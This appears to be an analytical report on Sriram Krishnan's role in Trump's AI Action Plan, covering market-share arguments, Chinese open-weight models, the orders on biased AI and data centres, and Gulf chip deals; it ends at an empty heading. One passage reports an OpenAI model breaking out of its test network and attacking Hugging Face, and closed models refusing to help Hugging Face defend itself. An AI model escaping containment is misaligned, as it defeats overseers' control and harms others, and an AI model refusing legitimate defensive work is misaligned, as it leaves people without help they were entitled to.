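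Reports differed on whether Sacks was still AI and crypto czar. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* quoted an unnamed senior adviser to the president as saying "David will always be his crypto and AI czar", and took this to mean that Sacks would keep his duties. But an administration official told the Daily Signal that Sacks would no longer serve as czar (Mitchell 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*).

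The second account is right. It matches what Sacks himself said on 26 March. Axios also wrote in June that he had left earlier in the year to join PCAST, and the Revolving Door Project dated his resignation to March. The remark to Fox Business reads more like praise for Sacks's standing with Trump than a description of his employment.

Sacks said he left because of the limit on the days he could work. Bose noted that earlier in March he had publicly urged the United States to "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran, a rare position for a prominent member of the administration, but she did not connect the remark to his departure. Neither she nor Mitchell reported how many days he had worked.

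Sacks's PCAST role was less new than the coverage suggested. Trump had said in December 2024 that Sacks would lead the council, and Warren addressed him as its chair in a March 2025 letter. In 2026 he gained a full set of colleagues, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*. Marc Andreessen was also a member. By July, the Revolving Door Project counted 13 members, 12 of whom were industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI.

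PCAST can recommend policies but cannot carry them out. As co-chair, Sacks could advise on technologies other than AI, and he said he would keep helping to advance the AI legislative framework the White House had released on 20 March. AllMind AI's *Inside David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda* says that leaving his earlier post freed him from several conflict-of-interest constraints and that he would have influence through a new $100 million group, Innovation Council Action. It is a machine-written summary of an Axios article, so it is a poor basis for either claim. The first may also overstate the change, because members of federal advisory councils are often special government employees themselves.

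Sacks's circle was still prominent six months later. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) named the president's approach to AI after All-In, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, and called the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable".

Krishnan's move became public on 30 March 2026. Officials said he was joining the NEC to focus on AI, according to Axios' *Inside David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda*. The timing suggests the White House wanted someone to continue the daily work after Sacks left. The NEC was a sensible place for that work, since Baasch was already there. But none of these reports says that Krishnan inherited the title of czar or Sacks's access to Trump. He remained a senior policy adviser and left the government three months later.

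## How Krishnan argued for the plan in public

The White House launched the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 at "Winning the AI Race", a live podcast recording at the Andrew Mellon Auditorium in Washington. Sacks's podcast, All-In, hosted the event with the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of American legislators and technology investors. Sacks and his co-hosts interviewed Vance, Kratsios, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other executives in front of several hundred people. Goldman did not mention Krishnan among the speakers.

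Most of the talk was about beating China. Sacks opened by saying that the consequences of losing the race were "unthinkable". *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Bailey, 2025) reports that he also compared the moment to President Kennedy's declaration of the space race. Trump then announced the plan and signed the three executive orders. Tech Policy Press quoted him as promising "total industrial and technological supremacy".

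Ball thought the ceremony would help get the plan carried out. He told Statecraft that the president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries had announced it, and that the administration could hardly have shown more clearly that it cared. This mattered because agencies had no duty to follow the plan. Ball also called a presidential speech a "forcing function", since officials want their work to be ready and good before the president talks about it in public.

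In his last two or three weeks at OSTP, Ball noticed many more officials asking for the office's view and saying they were keen to carry out the plan. He credited this partly to press coverage, which was kinder than he had expected. But this was only the first month, and the launch could not serve as a deadline for later work. Ball's answer was to arrange more events that could, such as a cabinet secretary's visit to a new military test site for drones.

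### The case for winning

Krishnan began promoting the plan the following week. In No Priors' *America’s Plan to Dominate the Full AI Stack with Sriram Krishnan* (2025), a podcast episode released on 31 July, he discussed what winning the AI race would look like and why America should own the "full stack", from chips and models to agents and software. The episode summary also presents AI as the latest American cultural export and a source of soft power, or influence through attraction instead of force.

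He made the case more fully at Politico's AI & Tech Summit on 16 September. He said the country needed to make sure the world uses "American AI – our stack, our chips, our models", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). He summed up the plan in three steps: build data centres and power supplies, give American model companies the resources to compete, and get the rest of the world to use the results. He thought doing all this could make America's lead "insurmountable".

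Krishnan's summary of the plan left out its export controls and tests of advanced models. He did tell the Politico audience that the government had a role in testing standards and in keeping sensitive equipment from adversaries. But he treated these as exceptions to a general rule of leaving companies alone, and compared AI to the internet in the 1990s.

The next day, in an interview with Dan Primack at an Axios summit, Krishnan summed up the aim: "the metric is market share". In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he said that the race covers chips, models and applications, and that America wins if most of the world uses the American versions. He said this mattered for economic dominance and national security.

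Krishnan's emphasis changed with the occasion. At the Hill and Valley Forum on 24 March 2026, held in the auditorium where the plan was launched, he focused on energy. The Revolving Door Project quotes him as saying that the plan would make it easier to build power capacity and data centres, partly through permitting reform. Fortune (2026) reported that China came up in nearly every session that day. Krishnan wrote on X afterwards that everyone had seemed "so optimistic and energized", according to New India Abroad.

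He gave some of the background in Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, a podcast interview recorded on 28 July 2026, four weeks after he left the government. He said that hours before he was sworn in, he entered the White House on a guest pass to brief staff on DeepSeek, a new Chinese model. They wanted to know why it was doing so well and whether its makers could really work so cheaply. Two weeks into the job, at an AI summit in Paris, he met ambassadors angry that Biden's rules had kept American technology from their countries. He said they complained that the United States would not sell its allies something an American teenager could get.

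These stories help explain why Krishnan cared so much about who uses American technology, but they come from a friendly interview. The host, John Quinn, runs a law firm that represents Andreessen Horowitz, and he agreed with Krishnan on most points.

### Counting market share

Krishnan suggested to Primack measuring market share by tracking "token inferences". Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and inference means running a trained model. If every company reported how many tokens its models processed, one could add up the totals by country. This would measure actual use, including the use of free models, which sales figures leave out.

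Nobody has such totals, and Axios called the idea "aspirational", especially for Chinese technology. The best-known public counts come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Activant Capital, an investment firm, estimates that OpenRouter handles only 5–10% of the world's tokens and notes that start-ups are overrepresented among its users. Activant also says that a rival service, Fireworks, processes roughly nine times as many tokens as OpenRouter. That would give Fireworks between 45% and 90% of the world total, which is hard to believe, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or count something different.

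Even with perfect data, the answer would depend on what one counted. The figures in this table are invented, for an imaginary year with only American and Chinese suppliers.

| Invented measure | American | Chinese | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $80 billion | $20 billion | United States |
| Model use, in tokens | 600 trillion | 400 trillion | United States |
| Downloads of open-weight models | 3 million | 7 million | China |

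Each measure can be accurate. For example, an American company that downloads a Chinese model once and runs it all year on American chips adds to the American total for chips and to the Chinese totals for downloads and use.

Now suppose that companies process 400 trillion of those tokens on their own servers, where outsiders cannot count them, and that Chinese models account for 300 trillion of these. An analyst would see only the other 600 trillion tokens, 500 trillion of them on American models, and would report an American share of 83%. If private use then tripled with the same mix and nothing else changed, Chinese models would overtake American ones, by 1,000 trillion tokens to 800 trillion, but the analyst would still report an American share of 83%.

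Other people would choose a different measure. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argued in a lecture that there are at least five AI races, and that the United States is well ahead in some while China is close behind or leading in others. The Council on Foreign Relations titled a podcast episode "The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute."

By July 2026, Krishnan himself was using a looser test than a token count. When Quinn asked whether America was really ahead, Krishnan asked which models Quinn and his clients used, and then which AI companies had the most capital. Quinn named Claude and OpenAI. These questions are a poor substitute for a token count, because an American law firm's clients don't represent the world market and capital shows what investors expect more than what people use now.

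### Is market share the right goal?

Krishnan's side argues that countries and companies come to depend on the technology they build on. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that market share is a commercial aim and a poor guide to national security. Winning a customer is also much easier before a rival has done so, as Kratsios's earlier struggle against Huawei suggests.

But some dangers have little to do with sales. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. An attacker needs only one copy of such a model, so Zhipu could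 be a serious threat even with a tiny market share.

Under a token count, a security failure could even look like a success. According to the same report, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. Those answers would add to the American share of model use while helping Chinese competitors catch up.

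Another worry is that talk of a race discourages caution. If losing is unthinkable, any safety test that delays a release can look like help for China. Krishnan sometimes invited this criticism. The Revolving Door Project reported that at a 2026 AI summit in India, he said the European Union should be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism".

When Quinn raised the administration's more recent attempts to slow some releases, Krishnan replied that "two things can be true", and that the government could oppose bureaucracy and still protect banks, power plants and water systems from models with advanced hacking abilities. He also pointed out that the plan discusses risks at length, and argued that more innovation was the best way to deal with them.

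The administration's actions partly support Krishnan, because officials who talked constantly about winning stepped in when a model alarmed them. But he also said the government had felt "caught by surprise" by that model. Nine months earlier, the plan had called for testing dangerous capabilities, so officials should have been better prepared. It is much harder to say whether the race language was to blame, since new government programmes are often slow for ordinary reasons.

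The sharpest disagreement was over selling chips to China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the Axios summit a few hours before Krishnan. He argued that such sales are self-defeating because even older American chips help Chinese companies improve models that compete with American ones.

Krishnan replied at the Politico summit that the chip sales to China did little harm, because the chips were older, much weaker than the best American ones and limited in number. He compared them with the million of Nvidia's newest chips that Elon Musk planned to install by early 2026. At the Axios summit, he said the sales also did some good by keeping Chinese customers' money from Huawei, which would use it to develop better chips.

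Amodei and Krishnan could both be right, because chip sales to China raise the American share of chips and may lower the American share of models. Market share across the whole stack can settle the argument only if someone decides how much each layer is worth, and Krishnan did not offer a way to do that. His second reply also depends on China's cooperation. Beijing had just told its largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and if they obeyed, Huawei would get much of the business anyway.

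Axios noted another inconsistency. The administration was requiring Nvidia and other chipmakers to hand over part of their revenue from sales to China. If extra revenue helps Huawei develop faster, losing revenue presumably slows American companies down.

### Chinese models in American companies

The clearest test of Krishnan's aim so far has come from inside the United States. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found such models "already widely used across the American economy", mainly because they cost little, are easy to customize and perform almost as well as the best American systems.

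The chairmen cited Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. The three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One of Airbnb's assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

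Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it was summarizing the committees' report. A count of sales would therefore miss Airbnb's use of Qwen. A token count would include it only if Airbnb or its server provider disclosed how many tokens Airbnb used.

In September 2025, Krishnan said he wanted the world to use American models instead of Chinese ones. Well-known American companies are choosing Chinese models for some of their work, which is a setback for that aim. The committees' three cases do not show that America has lost its overall lead in models. The committees called them "illustrative, not exhaustive" and acknowledged that much of the use is hard to track. Companies may also use a cheap Chinese model for routine tasks and pay for an American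 one for harder work.

The chairmen were arguing for action as well as reporting facts. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release for the findings, says in its title that China is trying to get American companies "addicted". The chairmen base their warning on a comparison with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American networks and led Congress to fund a $5 billion removal programme. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without its maker's help. But the chairmen argue that replacing a model can take months, and that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

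Krishnan had conceded much of this four months earlier, when he said on Law Disrupted that America was "absolutely in the lead" but that the lead was small. American open-weight models were close to the Chinese ones, he said, "but probably not ahead". He thought the country had to find a way to win with open-weight models because companies want models they can control, adapt and run cheaply.

He also gave a security reason, which is better than his market-share argument. That July, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test network and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. By Krishnan's account, the leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, apparently because the work looked like hacking. The company turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which did the job well. Krishnan said he would have much preferred an American one.

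Politicians have started to respond. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). The AI Action Plan had set much the same goal sixteen months earlier but didn't fund it. Krishnan himself hopes that private companies, including Nvidia and the start-ups Thinking Machines and Reflection, will achieve it.

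## The orders on data centres and biased AI, and the plan's record since

The three executive orders that Trump signed with the AI Action Plan required agencies to carry out parts of it. One set up a programme to sell American AI abroad. The other two dealt with the chatbots the government buys and the federal permits data centres need.

### What the "woke AI" order requires

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump's order on political bias, lets agencies buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory.

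The second is ideological neutrality. A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump gave three examples of the bias he wanted to prevent, without naming the companies. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example is a plain factual error, which the truth-seeking principle would cover. The third is a moral judgment, and a neutral answer is much harder to agree on.

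The order's definition of DEI is also broader than these examples. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose a personnel officer asks a chatbot why an agency employs so few female engineers, and the chatbot summarizes the research on unconscious bias, including its weaknesses. That answer seems to satisfy the first principle, but an official could argue that it breaks the second, and the order provides no way to settle the argument.

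Suppliers can comply fairly easily. Trump told OMB to let them meet the second principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as test results, specifications or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). He also said agencies should avoid demanding a model's parameters. A company could arguably give its model a political slant, tell the buyer about it and stay within the rules.

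If a supplier breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the system.

### Krishnan, Sacks and Rufo

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Sacks and Krishnan were the architects of this order. The report is more specific than most descriptions of Krishnan's work because it connects him to a single policy. But readers cannot judge how much the unnamed sources knew, and "architect" is as vague a description of his role in the order as it is of his role in the plan. Other agencies also commented on the text before Trump signed it.

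Sacks has said that Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist best known for his campaign against critical race theory, helped define "woke". The order's list of objectionable concepts includes critical race theory, which fits Sacks's account. If Rufo did help, the most disputed passage in the order came at least partly from outside the government. Krishnan could have designed the rest, including the option to comply by disclosure, but no published evidence links him to a particular part.

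### From principles to contracts

OMB had 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the order, which gave it until 20 November 2025. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance three weeks late, on 11 December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the two principles mostly into paperwork. Agencies must ask each supplier for four things:

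- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data, usually called a "card"
- instructions or other help for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask for the system prompt, a description of the content filters or the results of bias tests. For example, a developer might test a model by asking it matched pairs of political questions and comparing the answers. The agency can also ask whether the developer altered the model to satisfy a foreign government's rules. Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable.

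Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticized the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. She is right on both points. Suppliers run the bias tests on OMB's list, and agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending them. Weak scrutiny lets a biased model through more easily, but a government that ran its own tests would have more power to punish companies for answers it disliked.

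The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many other agencies use, first proposed tougher terms. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the agency's first two drafts of a standard contract clause. The duty on suppliers became stricter between March and June 2026, but the final version was much looser.

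| Version | What the supplier must do | Wording on ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | Provide a model that follows both principles | Bars manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | Provide documents and accept contract terms on both principles | The same, without "such as DEI" |
| First GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the model complies | Names DEI as an example |
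| Second GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" that the model complies | Bars favouring "ideological dogma" in general |
| Final GSA clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer accurately and objectively | Drops the ban, but lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The March draft would also have stopped a model from refusing a request because of its supplier's own policies, which many companies use to prevent dangerous or abusive uses. GSA removed this provision in June. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had serious objections to the clause that summer. The "unbiased AI principles" were one of the main complaints.

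GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. It had dropped most references to those principles, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA also capped what a supplier could owe for removing a system at 25% of the affected order. But the government may suspend a model "at any time", and suppliers must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias.

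### Does the order encourage censorship?

Critics fear that companies will censor their models to keep government business, and that this will affect other users too, because companies usually sell much the same model to everyone. If an agency complains about an answer, a company may find it cheaper to change the model for all users than to maintain a separate government version.

In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this problem with the final clause. She supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She said officials could use the phrase to refuse to work with companies whose models produce content that the officials call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another rights group, thought an official could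 still try "to force the hand of a vendor", though he saw less room for political abuse than in the earlier drafts.

The administration replies that it is acting as a customer. In the order, Trump wrote that the government should be reluctant to regulate how privately sold AI models work but had an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and that the revised clause reflected this.

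The customer argument works well for accuracy. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarize case files needs the summaries to be right, and no company has to sell to the government. The argument works less well when officials decide which ideas count as ideological, because they may judge the answers by their own politics. GSA removed most of the part about ideology. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes showed how "unworkable" the requirement was, technically and contractually.

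None of this coverage mentions an agency cancelling a contract over a biased answer. That is only mildly reassuring, because a nervous company could quietly change its model long before a contract was at risk.

The Pentagon has kept closer to Trump's wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, told acquisition leaders on 20 October 2026 that compliance was mandatory. He gave them templates for choosing which documents to request, instructing bidders and writing the principles into contracts. Staff can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. A company selling one model through both GSA and the Pentagon may therefore have to promise "reasonable efforts" in one contract and compliance with the principles in the other.

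### Faster permits for data centres

Trump's second order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), is for very large projects. It defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electricity for AI, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes. Every data centre of that size qualifies for help.

The data centre order also covers many of the projects that supply data centres, such as power lines, gas pipelines and chip factories. These must have at least $500 million in committed investment, add more than 100 megawatts of demand or protect national security. The secretaries of defence, the interior, commerce and energy can each approve others. The order includes equipment for coal and gas power, but neither it nor the plan mentions solar or wind.

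The order mainly speeds up federal environmental reviews. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must study the effects of major federal actions before going ahead. Trump told agencies to find existing exemptions that could cover these projects. He also told them to work with the White House's environmental council on new exemptions for activities that normally have no significant effect.

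He also limited the reviews that federal money can trigger. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that it does not give the government substantial control. For example, a $600 million federal loan guarantee for a $2 billion data centre would cover 30% of the cost, so it would normally not require a review by itself. If the guarantee were $1.2 billion, or 60%, the presumption would not apply. Either project might still need federal permits for other reasons, such as building on wetlands.

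Several other provisions deal with those permits:

- The Environmental Protection Agency would develop or change rules under the main laws on air, water, toxic substances and contaminated land. It would also identify polluted sites that companies could reuse.
- The Army would consider a standard nationwide permit for work that affects streams and wetlands, which could replace some individual applications.
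- Wildlife officials would review common construction activities over the next ten years together, instead of starting again with each project.
- A federal permitting council could publish schedules for large projects and move eligible ones into FAST-41, an existing programme that coordinates and tracks agencies' reviews.

Trump also told the Interior and Energy departments to offer federal land for data centres, and the Pentagon to lease suitable land on military bases. The Commerce Department would organize financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

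Krishnan promoted this part of the plan at Politico's summit in September 2025 and at the Hill and Valley Forum the following March. These speeches show that he supported the policy, but not that he wrote the order, chose a site or got a permit approved. The Wall Street Journal's report about architects concerned the other order.

By August 2026, agencies had begun to use the new process. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, identified an expansion by QTS in Richmond as the first data centre project to get FAST-41 coverage. A technology campus in Ohio followed. The Energy Department had also chosen four federal sites for a first round of development. At one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina, officials had picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data centre with its own power supply.

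It is hard to credit the order with all of this. The Energy Department had named 16 possible sites in April 2025, three months before Trump signed the order. The Wilson Center also had not yet found evidence that permits were coming faster.

Federal permits are only one obstacle to building data centres. GovCIO's *One Year Later*, a review of the plan's first year, reported that environmental groups and local communities were worried about how much energy and water data centres use. The order does little to address these concerns, because it mostly speeds up decisions by federal agencies. A county that objects to a project can still use whatever zoning powers its state gives it.

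The administration acknowledged the problem in its legislative framework of March 2026, in which it asked Congress to address data centres' effects on local communities. According to the Wilson Center, the framework would leave zoning to the states, though it would override some of their AI laws. That is a significant concession for a policy meant to speed up construction, because zoning is one of the most useful powers local opponents have. A company that is refused local permission cannot build, even if federal review is faster.

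Electricity is another limit. The Energy Department has announced about $1.9 billion to improve power lines, and federal regulators have ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. According to the Wilson Center, both efforts could matter more than quicker environmental reviews, but neither had yet added transmission capacity or shortened the wait for a connection.

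### How much of the plan agencies have carried out

The whole plan had its first public check on 14 January 2026, when Kratsios testified to a House subcommittee. GovExec's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) reported that Democrats pressed him on how staff turnover in the government would affect the work, and that several members also raised the administration's budget. The questions were sensible because the plan had given agencies dozens of new tasks but carried no funding of its own. Democrats also attacked the administration's campaign against AI regulation in the states and abroad, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026).

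The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's briefing paper listed some early results, including a joint project by the National Science Foundation and Nvidia to pay for open AI models for scientists, which the Allen Institute for AI would build. The foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The government went further than the plan required, since none of its five actions on open models called for paying anyone to build one.

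But the paper also counted work that had started before the plan existed. The foundation had asked for comments on a new federal research strategy in April 2025, while Ball was still writing the first draft. Trump had also signed his order on AI education that month. Counting every related programme as a result of the plan would overstate its record.

The Wilson Center made a more careful count. It went through all 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence of progress up to 27 August 2026:

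| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public output completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

By this count, agencies had visibly acted on 70 of the 103 recommendations in thirteen months, which is respectable for a document with no legal force. Only seven were complete, meaning that an agency had produced the required public output, such as a report or programme, whether or not it worked. Most of the evidence consisted of guidance, calls for comments, funding announcements and similar documents.

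The 33 unverifiable recommendations are hard to interpret. Several parts of the plan concern intelligence and defence, where agencies may have acted in secret. Other recommendations may have stalled. The audit's tone is also favourable to the administration. It attributes the lack of finished infrastructure to how hard it has become to build in America, which is partly fair, but making it easier to build was one of the plan's main promises.

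The toolbox to help agencies buy AI is one of the plan's actions that the government has completed. GSA launched USAi, a free platform on which agencies can test and use AI tools, in August 2025, and it has negotiated government-wide deals with AI companies. There is less evidence that agencies now buy better systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

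The plan's biosecurity work is behind schedule, particularly its proposal on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening rules from 2024 still apply to federally funded life sciences, but the Wilson Center found no new government-wide system with the enforcement the plan had asked for. It also found no sign of the promised arrangement for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. This is one of the more worrying gaps, because the plan treated AI-assisted biological attacks as a serious risk.

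No agency seems to have announced dropping any of the plan's actions, and the Wilson Center has no category for abandoned ones. The closest case is the proposed market for computing power, which the government has not created. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements on new ways to finance AI computing, but these agreements would mainly help investors and companies that build data centres. Researchers have gained more from the National AI Research Resource, which has supported over 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

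Other reviewers were more favourable. GovCIO marked the anniversary with a list of new programmes, including a Pentagon chatbot service that had passed 1.5 million users by June. That figure shows that staff are trying the tools but gives little indication of whether they do their jobs better. GovCIO expected attention to move from launches to results in the second year.

### Krishnan's part in carrying it out

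Krishnan says he spent a year helping to carry out the plan. The dates roughly fit, since he left the government just over eleven months after the White House published it. For most of that time, his job also fit the claim. He was OSTP's senior AI adviser until he moved to the National Economic Council in March 2026, and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee wrote that OSTP would oversee the work.

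The two orders also gave OSTP specific jobs. OMB had to consult OSTP's director on the guidance about biased AI, and the Commerce Department had to consult the office on its financing scheme. Agencies had to send the director lists of loans, grants and other support that could help data centres. Ball had left in August 2025, so Krishnan was an obvious person on the staff to read all this and chase late replies.

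This makes his claim believable, but the evidence is circumstantial. The Wilson Center does not mention him in its audit. Vought, GSA and Tenaglia produced the public documents that put the order on biased AI into effect, and GSA and Tenaglia finished theirs after Krishnan had left. An adviser's calls and meetings rarely leave a public record, so he may have done much that outsiders cannot see. Still, nobody has identified an action that an agency completed because he intervened.

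### The two orders in December 2026

Both orders remain in force. The one on biased AI now affects everyday purchasing, though in a weaker form than Trump signed. GSA's clause took effect on 19 October, and the agency planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its normal rules, so the clause must still go through formal rulemaking and another round of public comments. OMB's guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless its director extends it.

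The data centre order has produced a permitting route and a small group of federal sites. As of late August, the Wilson Center could not identify a finished data centre or any new power supply that resulted from the plan. At Savannah River, Amentum still needed a final lease, permits, and safety and security reviews before it could build.

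## Selling American AI abroad

Trump's third order of 23 July 2025 concerned exports. It followed a change of policy in May, when his administration, within a few days, dropped Biden's limits on how many AI chips most countries could buy and agreed to very large sales in the Gulf. Krishnan travelled to promote the new policy and explained it in public, so his role in it is easier to see than his role in the other two orders.

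### Biden's three groups of countries

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred. Most countries, including India, Israel and the Gulf states, could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027, and more only if their governments or companies accepted extra security conditions.

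Chips sold to a third country can end up serving China if someone smuggles them there or a Chinese company rents them over the internet. The rule capped sales to limit how much computing power China could gain this way. The main objection was that friendly countries that could not buy American chips might turn to Huawei.

Krishnan shared that objection, which he discussed on the technology talk show TBPN on 19 May 2025. He thought the rule had split the world into countries with chips and countries without them, according to TBPN Digest's written summary of the interview, *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025).

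The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, removed the text from the regulations 18 months later through a new chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the government never enforced the old one.

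Krishnan supported the withdrawal, but it was probably not his decision. Ball told Statecraft that White House staff had heavily influenced chip controls under Biden, whereas Trump's White House generally took the view, "That's Commerce's rule and we're going to let Commerce do it". He added that the White House and Commerce still worked together, so Krishnan could have argued for the withdrawal.

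### What the Gulf states agreed to

Trump toured the Gulf the same week. In Abu Dhabi, he and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled the first phase of an AI campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about as much power as four million American homes use. The first phase is 1 gigawatt, ten times the threshold for a large data centre in Trump's permitting order. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, leads the project with American partners.

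Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres there. Humain, Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, began with an order for 18,000 Nvidia chips.

Krishnan set out the terms of the UAE partnership on TBPN a few days after the tour. For every megawatt of data centres built in the UAE, investors would have to pay for a megawatt in the United States. If the whole campus were built, the United States would gain another 5 gigawatts. He presented this as additional investment and thought the press had overlooked it. Whether it is additional is hard to test, because nobody can know what Gulf investors would have built in America without the deal.

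American companies would run and maintain the vast majority of the chips. Krishnan saw this as a gain in market share for American cloud providers, consistent with his later argument that market share is the measure of the AI race. There would also be physical checks to stop anyone moving the chips to China, and controls on remote access. An inspector counting machines in Abu Dhabi can tell whether any are missing, but the operator has to know who its customers are to tell whether someone in Shanghai is using them.

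Krishnan argued that a country that had bought American chips, tuned its models to them and built applications on those models would find it very expensive to start again with Chinese equipment. He compared American AI to Microsoft's Windows and Office, which customers found harder to leave the longer they used them. He described the UAE deal as a template for others.

### Krishnan's part in the Gulf talks

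Krishnan went to the Middle East with a technology delegation ahead of Trump's visit. The New York Times quoted him as saying "we want American A.I. to spread". Some biographical accounts say he negotiated with the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, over AI and trade. They don't say what he proposed or won, so they are weak evidence that he shaped the Saudi agreement.

The Revolving Door Project credits Sacks with the UAE negotiations. Krishnan clearly knew the terms well by 19 May, but he could have learned them either by helping to negotiate them or from a thorough briefing. The safest conclusion is that he took part in the diplomacy and became one of the main people explaining the result.

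### From announcements to licences

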